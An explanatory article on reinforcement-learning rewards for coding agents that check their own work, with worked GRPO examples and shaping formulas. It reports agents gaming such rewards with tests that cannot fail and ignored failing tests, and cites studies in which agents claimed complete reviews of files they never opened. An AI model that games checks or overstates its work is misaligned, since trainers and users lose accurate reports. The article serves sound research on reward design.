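# Rewarding AI agents for checking their work, and how they game the reward

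## What can be rewarded when an agent checks its own work?

Coding agents and computer-use agents are language models that use tools. They run shell commands, edit files or click through web pages, read the results, and continue until they declare the task finished. Developers improve them by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a program or a judge gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training updates the model to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

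Before finishing, an agent will often take verification actions, such as running tests, inspecting a diff (the list of changed lines) or re-reading a file, to find out whether its work is right. Some trainers reward these actions, hoping for agents that catch their own mistakes. But an agent can perform them without learning anything about whether its work is right, and still get the reward.

### The training loop

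Suppose a software project has a function that turns text into dates. The project writes the day first, so "05/03/2026" should come out as 5 March, but the function returns 3 May. It handles "25/03/2026" correctly because there is no 25th month, so the code tries reading the day first. An agent receives a user's report of the bug and a copy of the code.

The agent works in a loop of steps. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for training agents, uses a common form of this loop, in which each step has a thought (text the model writes for itself), an action such as a shell command, and an observation (the command's output). After some steps, the code contains a candidate, the first complete solution. The agent may then write and run tests and fix any problems they reveal, or skip this checking. It ends by submitting a patch and making a final claim that the bug is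 fixed, that it isn't, or that there is a 70% chance that it is.

The trainer holds tests that the agent never sees. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark from Tencent, uses two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on a reference solution; here, one would require "05/03/2026" to be read as 5 March. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions and check that the patch hasn't broken what already worked, such as reading "25/03/2026" as 25 March. In the simplest scheme, a patch earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

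To turn rewards into an update, many trainers compare several attempts at the same task. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. The model makes G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, and attempt i gets a group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Say the agent tries the date bug four times and only one patch passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. *COPO* (2025), which builds on the method, has a plain description of what follows: attempts with above-average reward become more likely, and attempts with below-average reward become less likely.

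Only differences in reward within the group matter. If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Peng and colleagues therefore draw 16 attempts per task and pick eight, aiming for three to five passes among them. Any bonus that every attempt earns cancels out in the same way.

In the basic version, every token (roughly, a word fragment) the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. The recorded runs in Peng and colleagues' training set average 47.5 turns and about 21,000 tokens, so the same advantage applies to a lot of behaviour. If a passing attempt contains a good fix and a pointless test, the update reinforces both. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. This helps to show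 which steps deserve credit, but it requires a way to score each step.

### Four things a trainer can pay for

In the date bug example, a trainer could reward the agent for a patch that passes, for checking its work, for the quality of the check, or for making a true final claim, and each of these rewards requires different evidence.

Outcome reward depends only on whether the patch passes, so the trainer needs just the submitted code and the hidden tests and can discard the rest of the record. The tests are a proxy for correctness and can themselves be wrong. Wang and colleagues excluded seven of 100 sampled tasks for defects, five of them because the tests demanded behaviour that the specifications never mentioned. Outcome reward also ignores how the agent produced the patch. Peng and colleagues point to the case of an agent that ignores a failing check and submits anyway. If its patch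 happens to pass, it gets the same reward as an agent that reproduced the bug, confirmed the fix and guarded against new breakage.

A verification bonus is a fixed reward for taking a verification action, whatever the result. To give it, the trainer needs a list of the agent's actions and a rule for which ones count, and that rule is harder to write than it sounds. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 500 issues from open-source Python projects and identified new test files by their names. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote tests for 2.4% of the issues, but it could still have run the project's existing tests or a quick check on the command line, which the rule would not count. It solved 71.8% of all the issues. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote tests for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

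Models differ in too many ways for that comparison to settle much. Chen and colleagues got more informative evidence by asking GPT-5.2 to write tests. It began doing so on 93.2% of the issues but solved 359, the same number as before. With one run per issue, the confidence interval extends almost three percentage points either way, so there may be a small benefit but probably not a large one.

Rewarding the quality of a check takes much more evidence: what the agent ran, what output it got, and what it did next. Usually another language model reads this record and scores it against written criteria, and the resulting reward is called rubric credit. Rubric credit and the verification bonus are both process rewards, meaning they reward how the agent worked, regardless of the result. Even a full record does not settle whether a check reached the right verdict, because a passing test can look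 the same whether the agent's work is right or wrong.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, got round this by replaying runs. Language-model judges marked the point in each run at which a candidate first existed. The researchers re-ran the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and applied the official evaluation to the candidate. Across ten agents working on command-line tasks, the agents checked their candidates in 99.53% of runs but detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones. When a check found no error, the candidate was correct only 51.52% of the time. Luo and colleagues raise the possibility that the software around the model encouraged so much checking. Still, when agents check this often, a verification bonus would go to nearly every attempt and mostly cancel out of the group-relative advantage, and it would not reward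 good checks more than bad ones.

For agents that use web pages, the record includes screenshots, and judges vary in how much of the record they receive. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compare their own judge with two earlier ones. WebVoyager's judge receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the action history, so it has to guess from the screenshots what the agent checked. WebJudge receives the action history and selected screenshots but not the final answer, so it has no final claim to score. The judge that Rosset and colleagues built receives the action history, screenshots and final answer, and it scores process and outcome separately. The separate scores are meant for cases such as an agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall, where the agent did its part well but the user doesn't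 get the product.

The remaining option is a claim-accuracy reward, which depends on whether the agent's final claim is true. The trainer compares the claim with the hidden test results and doesn't need to examine the steps in between. If the agent states a probability, a scoring formula can give partial credit.

A claim to have *verified* a patch needs different evidence from a claim that the patch works, because a patch can be right by luck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a claim of verification as supported only if the agent ran a relevant check on the delivered code after its last edit. The study's review reached a yes or no for 250 of the 252 runs in its queue, so it is usually possible to tell whether the claim is supported, but doing so requires going back to the record of the run.

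### Four runs at the date bug

The differences are easier to see on particular runs. Here are four ways the job might go.

- Real check: the agent edits the function and writes a test that expects 5 March for "05/03/2026". The test fails, the agent repairs its edit, and the test passes. The agent claims success, and the patch passes the hidden tests.
- Test that cannot fail: the agent makes a wrong edit and then tests only that the function returns some date or other. The test passes, the agent claims success, and the patch fails the hidden tests.
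- Failing test ignored: the agent makes a wrong edit, writes the good test, sees it fail and submits anyway with a claim of success. The patch fails.
- No check: the agent makes a correct edit, runs nothing, and says truthfully that it is not sure whether the patch works. The patch passes.

| Run | Outcome reward | Verification bonus | Rubric credit | Claim-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
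| Real check | full | full | full | full |
| Test that cannot fail | none | full | low, if the judge spots the problem | none |
| Failing test ignored | none | full | some for the test, none for the response | none |
| No check, "not sure" | full | none | none | partial |

Outcome reward separates working patches from broken ones, but gives the unchecked patch the same reward as the checked one. The verification bonus is worse. It rewards the real check, the test that cannot fail and the ignored failure equally, and only the run in which the agent admitted that it did not know falls below the group average. Claim-accuracy reward ranks the runs more sensibly, with the real check at the top and the admission of doubt in the middle, but it does not separate the test that cannot fail from the ignored failure. The trainer needs a judge to make that distinction by examining the test and the agent's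 response to it.

If the edit behind the test that cannot fail is instead correct, that run earns the same outcome reward, verification bonus and claim-accuracy reward as the run with the real check. A grader can then tell the two runs apart only by judging the check itself from the run's record. Over many tasks, an agent with uninformative tests should still earn less, because it will sometimes claim success for broken code and lose reward.

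### Empty checks

An empty check is one that could not have failed, or one whose result does not affect what the agent submits or says.

Whether a check could have failed depends on the mistake. A test of "25/03/2026" would catch a function that crashes but not the date bug, since the old code passes it too. Other tests can catch almost no mistakes. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, includes rules for spotting them: tests with no assertion (a line that fails unless some condition holds), tests that assert "True", and tests that catch and discard their own errors.

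In subtler cases, a check passes for the wrong reason. The benchmark *Doc2Harness* (2026) has models build the software that surrounds a coding agent, and one of its tests checks whether a file-reading tool refuses to read outside its permitted folder. The forbidden text may be absent because the tool blocked the access or because the tool cannot read any file. The benchmark's remedy is a positive control, an ordinary access that must succeed before the pass counts. A date test that only rules out 3 May has the same weakness, because a function that returns nothing would pass it.

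A more direct method is to break the code on purpose and see whether the agent's tests fail. In one task of *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, the broken version of a mail-handling function only returned 0. GPT-5.4 had written assertions that the result was 0, that a certain call had happened zero times and that two messages were present. All three hold for the broken version. The top models repeatedly wrote weak assertions like these. Sometimes an agent had tested the wrong scenario because it had misunderstood the codebase, so a test that passes on broken code doesn't prove that the agent was gaming the reward.

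Printed output is a borderline case. In the test files that Chen and colleagues collected, statements that print a value outnumber assertions for every model with enough files to count. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per solved issue for which it wrote tests. A print does not fail when the value is wrong, but it can still be a real check if the agent reads the value and would have acted on a wrong one.

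A check is also empty when the agent ignores a failing test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers 249 submissions of engineering code that failed an independent evaluation, in some cases after passing the agent's own checks. It analyzes how agents tested their code separately from how they interpreted or acted on the evidence. An agent can be right to dismiss a failure, because the test may have failed before the agent changed anything. The agent can show this by running the test on the original code. Wang and colleagues label whether an agent that dismissed a failure had such a baseline test, left its excuse unverified, or contradicted the excuse elsewhere in the record. If the agent ran the baseline test, the failure influenced what it did, so the check was not empty.

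### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. The causal one, in which the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't bring it about, fits checking best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answer length. Length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better. Tests may correlate with good patches in the same way, because careful work produces both.

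Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor true reward. They also proved that, if one allows every randomised way of behaving, a stand-in can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. So any reward for checking that varies at all can be hacked in principle, though it takes experiments to find out whether training finds the hack.

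*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a trained system is hacking if it ends up with lower true reward than a baseline. In its example, a traffic controller rewarded for average speed has self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely, a worse result than ordinary human driving. If the true reward is working code, this definition would not count an agent as hacking when its patches are exactly as good as before but now come with a test that cannot fail. Yet the agent would collect a verification bonus without finding anything out, so the wider definition is better suited to rewards for checking.

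## Why do trainers add rewards for checking at all?

Outcome reward already favours checking to some extent. If testing and repairing a patch makes it more likely to pass, training will reinforce attempts that include testing. Trainers who add a reward for checking think this indirect pressure is too weak. They point to patches that pass by luck, groups of attempts that all fail, and agents that overstate what they have done. A bonus for checking also assumes that agents check too rarely, which researchers have measured directly.

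### Lucky patches

Outcome reward is the same for a lucky patch as for a tested one, which is one reason Peng and colleagues give for rewarding checks. A lucky guess is harmless by itself, but an agent that habitually guesses will also submit wrong guesses without checking them.

Such mistakes can make later work more likely to fail. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code the agent had left behind. Requests failed about twice as often when the codebase was already broken as when it was clean, and agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the failing tests.

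Outcome reward can teach an agent to check its work, but the signal is noisy. If checking raises the chance of a passing patch from 50% to 60%, and four of the eight attempts in a group include checks, the checked attempts will pass more often than the unchecked ones in about 48% of groups. They will pass equally often in 26% and less often in the other 26%, where training will discourage checking. The average over many groups still favours checking, so an extra reward for checking would mainly speed up learning. If checking doesn't raise the pass rate, outcome reward doesn't encourage it. That may have been the case when Chen and colleagues got GPT-5.2 to write more tests but it didn't solve more issues.

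### Groups in which every attempt fails

A model also learns nothing from outcome reward when every attempt in a group fails, which can happen on many tasks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) covers four models, each run five times on each of 50 coding tasks. On 33 tasks, Llama 4 Maverick submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. The same happened with GPT-5 on 19 tasks.

Failed attempts can still contain useful work. Peng and colleagues looked for it by showing a model a complete failed run, along with the test outcome, and asking how likely success had looked at each step. If V(s_t) is that estimate at step t, the credit for the step is the change it produced:

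c_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

In 98.9% of the failed runs, the estimate rose while the agent explored the code and fell as the agent approached the bad submission. Hindsight probably explains some of the fall, since the model had access to the run's outcome. Peng and colleagues then trained on the stretches where each step raised the estimate by at least 0.05, using ordinary imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

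The useful work in those stretches was mostly finding the right files and partly diagnosing the bug, so a reward for checking would leave much of it unrewarded. Trainers can also deal with all-failing groups in other ways. Before reinforcement learning, Peng and colleagues tried each candidate task eight times and kept only those with a pass rate above zero and no higher than 50%, which removed many of the tasks likely to produce all-failing groups. They also had a larger model score the smaller model's output token by token, which raised the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, from 61.4% to 66.1% without any outcome reward. All-failing groups are therefore a reason to want more detailed rewards, but not specifically rewards for checking. Peng and colleagues add rubric credit for checking because a larger model's scores don't show whether the agent verified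 its work.

### Overstated success

If a grader sees only an agent's final report, the agent can earn reward by appearing to have finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents report work they didn't do. They gave agents five review jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. Each job covered 100 to 519 files, few enough to fit in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the study.

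Eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, ran in their makers' command-line tools. Four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. There were 1,140 runs in total. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line unique to it. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

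Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Overall, 80.4% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

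These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus.

They suggest, but didn't test, that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because graders may rate a report that admits a gap below one that claims to be complete. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough for agents to do everything they reported, so training never distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. To support the first explanation, they cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still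 misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

Even if the conjecture is right, it only weakly supports a verification bonus. A convincing report doesn't increase an outcome reward based on hidden tests, because those tests don't check the agent's final claim. The problem arises when graders can't compare the report with what happened, and a trainer could address it by giving them the full record or by rewarding truthful reports.

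More thorough work may also reduce the number of misleading reviews, though not by making the reports more candid. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the job to subagents (further copies of the model), incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of these that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to about 183.

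### How often agents already check

Checking was common among the terminal agents whose runs Luo and colleagues replayed. They ran each of the ten models three times on the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The judge models classified only the agent's first round of checks on each candidate, up to the first repair those checks prompted. The table gives the average and range across the ten models.

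| Rate | Out of | Share in which | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | all candidates | the agent then checks the candidate | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Detection | wrong candidates | the checks expose an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Precision of an error signal | candidates with an exposed error | the candidate is wrong | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Correct pass | right candidates | the checks expose no error | 90.25% | 87–93% |
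| Reliability of a pass | candidates whose checks exposed no error | the candidate is right | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Repair | wrong candidates with an exposed error | the final work is right | 49.36% | 24–76% |

On average, about 32 of every 100 candidates were right. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that checks exposed errors in about 42 of the other 68 and missed them in the remaining 26, and that agents then repaired about 21 of the 42.

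The reliability of a pass depends on how often candidates are right to begin with. Let a be the share of right candidates, c the correct pass rate and d the detection rate. Leaving out the few checks with no usable result, the chance that a passing candidate is right is

a·c / (a·c + (1 − a)(1 − d))

With a = 0.32, c = 0.90 and d = 0.61, this comes to 0.52, close to the measured rate. A pass raised the chance that the work was right from 32% to about 52%, which is useful evidence but not enough to justify stopping.

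Even listing a file to see that it existed counted as a check, so 99.53% is not a rate of serious testing. An error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent did not notice it at first. Some of the failed repairs may therefore be errors that the agent overlooked.

Stronger models were not better at detecting their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.60% of its wrong candidates, compared with 69.75% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to catch. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75.46% of the exposed errors, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired only 23.65%. Across the ten models, the repair rate correlated closely with final accuracy (r = 0.98). Some of that correlation is automatic, because every successful repair adds to final accuracy.

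All ten models used the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Luo and colleagues doubt that the scaffold explains the high rate of checking, since its basic prompt doesn't tell the model to run tests or inspect its work. But their instructions to the judges mention confirmation prompts, and asking an agent to confirm that a task is complete could lead it to check its work.

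A verification bonus could add checks to fewer than one in 200 of these candidates. Far more of them fail because the checks miss the error or the agent can't fix it.

### Better checks and better repairs

More checking can hurt performance if the checks are poor. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) used one agent to write tests and another to repair code in response. The repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without these tests. It solved 57.3% with tests from an untrained agent built on the same model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol.

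Tao and colleagues also explain why an agent's own tests miss its mistakes. Suppose a function fails when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may fix the function for ordinary lists and then test only ordinary lists. The test passes because it omits the same case as the patch, and more tests from the same agent may omit it too.

Agents often fail to fix their mistakes even when they are told that their work is wrong, so detection is only part of the difficulty. When told only that verification had failed, the agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested repaired between a tenth and a third of the mistakes they had missed. They repaired between a quarter and a half when they were also told which test had failed.

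Luo and colleagues tried to teach both skills by distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). Once the student has a candidate solution, the teacher takes over in the same terminal, with instructions to check the solution against the task, fix any defects and check again. Luo and colleagues keep only the runs that pass the official evaluation, delete those checking instructions and train the student to imitate the teacher's part. The student thus sees examples of how to check for the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

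The new method raised accuracy on TerminalBench 2.1 by 9.74, 16.85 and 11.61 percentage points for three Qwen3.5 models. These results were 8.61, 8.24 and 4.49 points higher than those from imitating complete teacher runs on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the training had not targeted, imitating complete runs lowered accuracy by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed it by −2.20, +2.20 and +4.27 points.

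Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. Averaged over the three models, first candidates became 5.50 points more accurate, and the net gain from later work grew by 7.24 points. The results are evidence that training can improve what agents do after they have a candidate, but the method doesn't reward checking, so they aren't evidence that process reward is the way to do it.

### Where a bonus might have more to add

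Checking is less common in some other settings, depending on what counts as a check. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), six models each built the same small web service 15 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the finished program's demo in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still ran the compiler about twice per trial, and Luo and colleagues would count compiling a finished candidate as a check. A bonus for any check might change little even here, while a bonus for running the whole program could change behavior more. The study covers only one task, and its models are now old.

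Small models don't necessarily check less. In the terminal study, Qwen3.5-9B checked 99.59% of its candidates. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tests rules for ending a coding agent's run early, and its results are more mixed. One rule requires the agent to run the project's own tests, and in one case it never triggered. Qwen3.5-9B ran tests often, but they rarely passed. Under another rule, which also counted the agent's own scripts as checks, 43% of the runs by another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had a passing check.

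Luo and colleagues' rates come only from terminals and may not carry over to graphical interfaces. A web page often has no test to run, and an agent may have to go back and read the order page to check an order, which takes extra steps. An agent that receives a screenshot after every action also sees some evidence without asking for it, so a trainer would have to decide when looking at the screen counts as checking.

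Agents also have room to improve on long reviews, since those in the overclaiming study often left files unopened. A trainer could reward an agent for every file it opens, but the agent could collect that reward by printing one line from each. Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

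## Why does a fixed bonus for checking attract empty checks?

A fixed bonus is the same whether a test would expose the date bug or only checks that the function returns a date. The weaker test is easier to write, so an agent can collect the bonus with less effort. But a real check also helps the patch pass, and that may outweigh the effort saved. Some simple models with made-up numbers show when each kind of test gives the agent the better result. They assume the agent settles on whatever earns the most reward on average, which training encourages but doesn't always achieve.

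### When a bonus produces real checks

Let v be the amount a real check adds to the expected outcome reward. If passing is worth 1 and the check raises the chance of passing from 50% to 58%, v is 0.08. A real check costs c_r and an empty one costs c_e, which is usually smaller. These costs are whatever the trainer subtracts for extra steps, plus any success the agent loses by running out of time or context. Either check earns the bonus b. Compared with not checking, the agent gains:

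- real check: v + b − c_r
- empty check: b − c_e

The difference between the two is v − (c_r − c_e), since b cancels out. A larger bonus makes both checks more attractive relative to not checking, but it does not affect the choice between them.

Without a bonus, the agent makes a real check when v is above c_r. With a bonus larger than c_e, an empty check beats no check, and a real check beats an empty one when v is above c_r − c_e. Such a bonus therefore adds real checks only where v is between c_r − c_e and c_r, and it produces empty checks where v is lower. Here are three cases with c_r = 0.05, c_e = 0.01 and b = 0.10.

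| v | Real check, no bonus | Real check, with bonus | Empty check, with bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.09 | none: the agent already makes real checks |
| 0.045 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.09 | a real check instead of no check |
| 0.02 | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.09 | an empty check instead of no check |

The band is only as wide as the reward an agent loses by making an empty check, here 0.01. The smaller that loss, the fewer real checks a large bonus can add. If extra steps didn't reduce the reward, the band would disappear, because the agent would already make every check that helps and the bonus could add only useless ones.

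A bonus smaller than c_e works better in this model. At b = 0.008, the agent loses 0.002 on an empty check, while real checks become worthwhile wherever v is above 0.042. But to set such a bonus, the trainer would need to know the lowest c_e an empty check could have, and that check might be a one-line command that prints "ok".

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, describes a run in which the agent earned separate rewards for certain behaviours on top of the reward for right answers. At step 1302 the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The book attributes this to the agent earning each part of the reward independently, and says that changing the weights only moves the problem elsewhere. The cancellation of b is one reason to expect this, although the model does allow a very small bonus. The book's remedy is gating, or rewarding the behaviours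 only when the answer is correct.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case closer to empty checking, in which a model that judges answers earns reward when its critiques resemble those of human reviewers. When the reward depended on how many of the human critiques it matched, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised surplus critiques worked for a while, but with longer training the model began to repeat identical ones, which take little effort to produce and, like a test that cannot fail, find nothing new. Its process reward rose, but its outcome reward fell as its judgements got worse.

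### Where real checks are worth little

A check improves the outcome only if the candidate is wrong, the check exposes the error and the agent then fixes it. Ignoring false alarms, v is roughly the product of those three chances. On the terminal tasks that Luo and colleagues replayed, the chances averaged 0.68, 0.61 and 0.49, so v is about 0.20. At that value, checking is worth the resources it uses on almost any reasonable estimate, and a bonus adds little.

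If the tasks are easy and 98% of candidates are right, v is only about 0.006 with the same detection and repair rates. At the costs in the table, a large bonus would then produce empty checks. The same thing can happen on hard tasks if the agent is bad at repairs, because finding an error is worth less to an agent that can't fix it. Of every 100 wrong candidates, GPT-5.5 caught and repaired about 37, compared with about 16 for Qwen3.5-9B, even though Qwen3.5-9B exposed more errors.

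A trainer may still want real checks in these cases, because the harm to a user from an undetected error could be much greater than the reward an agent loses by failing a training task. The outcome reward then undervalues checking, and adding the same bonus to real and empty checks doesn't correct that.

### Can a bonus help an agent discover checking?

The model assumes that the agent already knows what each check is worth. A bonus might help an agent that never makes real checks, because such an agent cannot learn that v is high. Suppose an agent makes a real check in 1% of its attempts, and the trainer compares groups of eight attempts at the same task. About 92% of groups contain no real check, so the trainer cannot compare attempts with and without one. If a bonus gets the agent to check in half of its attempts, and one in five of those checks is real, then 57% of groups contain at least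 one real check. Outcome reward can then favour the real checks, and the trainer can later remove the bonus.

This is a reasonable argument for a temporary bonus, but it depends on three conditions. The agent must start out checking rarely, which was not true of the terminal agents. Some of the checks the bonus encourages must be real. Outcome reward must also favour real checks strongly enough to matter before empty ones become a habit.

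That last condition is the hardest to meet. An empty check earns its bonus every time, whereas a real check with v = 0.08 changes the result in only about one attempt in twelve. In this example, empty checks are also four times as common as real ones, so training has many more chances to reinforce them. The agent is likely to learn that checking earns a bonus well before it learns which checks help.

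Economists have studied a similar problem in employee pay. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs in which some parts are easier to measure than others. Paying more for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better with a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentives. For a coding agent, running a test is much easier to measure than working out what might be wrong with the patch. The analogy is imperfect because an employee on a fixed wage may do careful work without extra pay, while an agent in training may lose a careful habit once another behaviour earns more reward.

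### How a small bonus becomes a large one

Even a bonus that is small compared with the reward for passing can cause these problems when training uses group-relative advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This formula is common in this kind of training. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model to correct its own code for drawing charts.

Suppose eight attempts at a task all pass, and four of them also earn a bonus of 0.1. Four rewards are 1.1 and four are 1.0, so the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The attempts with the bonus get an advantage of (1.1 − 1.05) / 0.05 = +1, and the others get −1. In a group with no bonus where four attempts pass and four fail, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. So a bonus of 0.1 produces as strong a training signal as the difference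 between success and failure. A bonus of 0.001 would do the same, because the size of the bonus cancels when nothing else in the group varies.

A rare bonus has an even larger effect on the attempt that earns it. If only one of the eight passing attempts includes a check, that attempt gets about +2.65 and the others about −0.38.

The bonus has a much smaller effect when the outcomes differ. If four attempts pass and four fail, and half of each earn the 0.1 bonus, the passing attempts get an advantage of about +1.09 with the bonus and +0.90 without it. The failing attempts get about −0.90 with it and −1.09 without it. The bonus therefore moves the advantage by about 0.2, a tenth of the effect of passing.

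The bonus's effect therefore depends on how often all the attempts in a group have the same outcome. At a pass rate of 50%, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. At 90%, all eight attempts pass in 43% of groups, and at 95%, in 66%. As the agent improves, a bonus that had little effect early in training can come to dominate many updates.

When every attempt in a group passes, a real check has no visible benefit. Suppose four of eight passing attempts include a real check and four an empty one, and the amounts in the earlier table are subtracted from their rewards. The attempts with real checks get 1.05 and those with empty checks get 1.09. Normalisation turns these rewards into −1 and +1, so training pushes the agent away from real checks at full strength because of a 0.04 difference. Groups with mixed outcomes may push the other way, but they become rarer as the agent improves.

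A similar problem arises in groups where every attempt fails. *A-RSI* (2026), a method for training a model on tasks it generates itself, adds small rewards for formatting an answer properly and for committing to one. These rewards are too small for any wrong answer to outrank a right one. But in a test on 1,000 generated tasks, correct formatting always raised the reward when correctness stayed the same, and *A-RSI* warns that when all the answers are wrong, training can still optimise for these extras. The test scored constructed answers, so it shows that a model could raise its reward this way, but not that the trained model did. A verification bonus would give coding agents the same opportunity on tasks they cannot yet solve.

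Trainers can reduce the magnification by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The bonus in the all-passing group is then worth ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 for passing or failing in the evenly split group. Trainers can also choose groups with mixed outcomes, as Peng and colleagues do. Both methods keep the bonus small relative to the reward for success, but neither rewards real checks more than empty ones.

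### Rewards that an agent cannot collect by going in circles

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning, caused problems long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In early runs they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal.

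Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the cyclist, the potential could be higher the closer it is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1, the extra reward is just the change in potential. Riding ten metres towards the goal earns something, and riding ten metres back loses the same amount, so a full circle earns nothing.

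This is safe because the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are added up over a whole attempt. Each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the final potential minus the starting potential. All attempts at a task begin in the same state, so if the potential is always zero once the task is over, the extra rewards add up to the same total however the agent behaves. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which option is best. The intermediate terms also cancel with discounting.

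A seemingly sensible verification bonus fails this condition. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 0.1 for the first test run after each edit, so that rerunning a test on unchanged code earns nothing. The agent can still add a blank line, run the test, delete the line and run the test again. Each cycle earns two bonuses, so five cycles earn 1.0, as much as a patch that passes. The agent gains from each cycle if the bonus is larger than the reward it loses by making one edit and running one test.

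The version based on potentials would set Φ to 0.1 when the agent has tested the current code and to 0 otherwise. The agent gains 0.1 by testing and loses 0.1 when it edits again, so cycles of testing and editing earn nothing. It also loses 0.1 when it submits tested code, because the potential has to return to zero at the end. Without that last deduction, the agent would keep a bonus for any test, including an empty one.

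Even if an agent never returns to an earlier state because its record keeps growing, it would lose all of a potential-based bonus at submission. A trainer could define the potential as the total bonus collected so far, so that each test raises it by 0.1, but this potential would also have to fall to zero when the agent submits.

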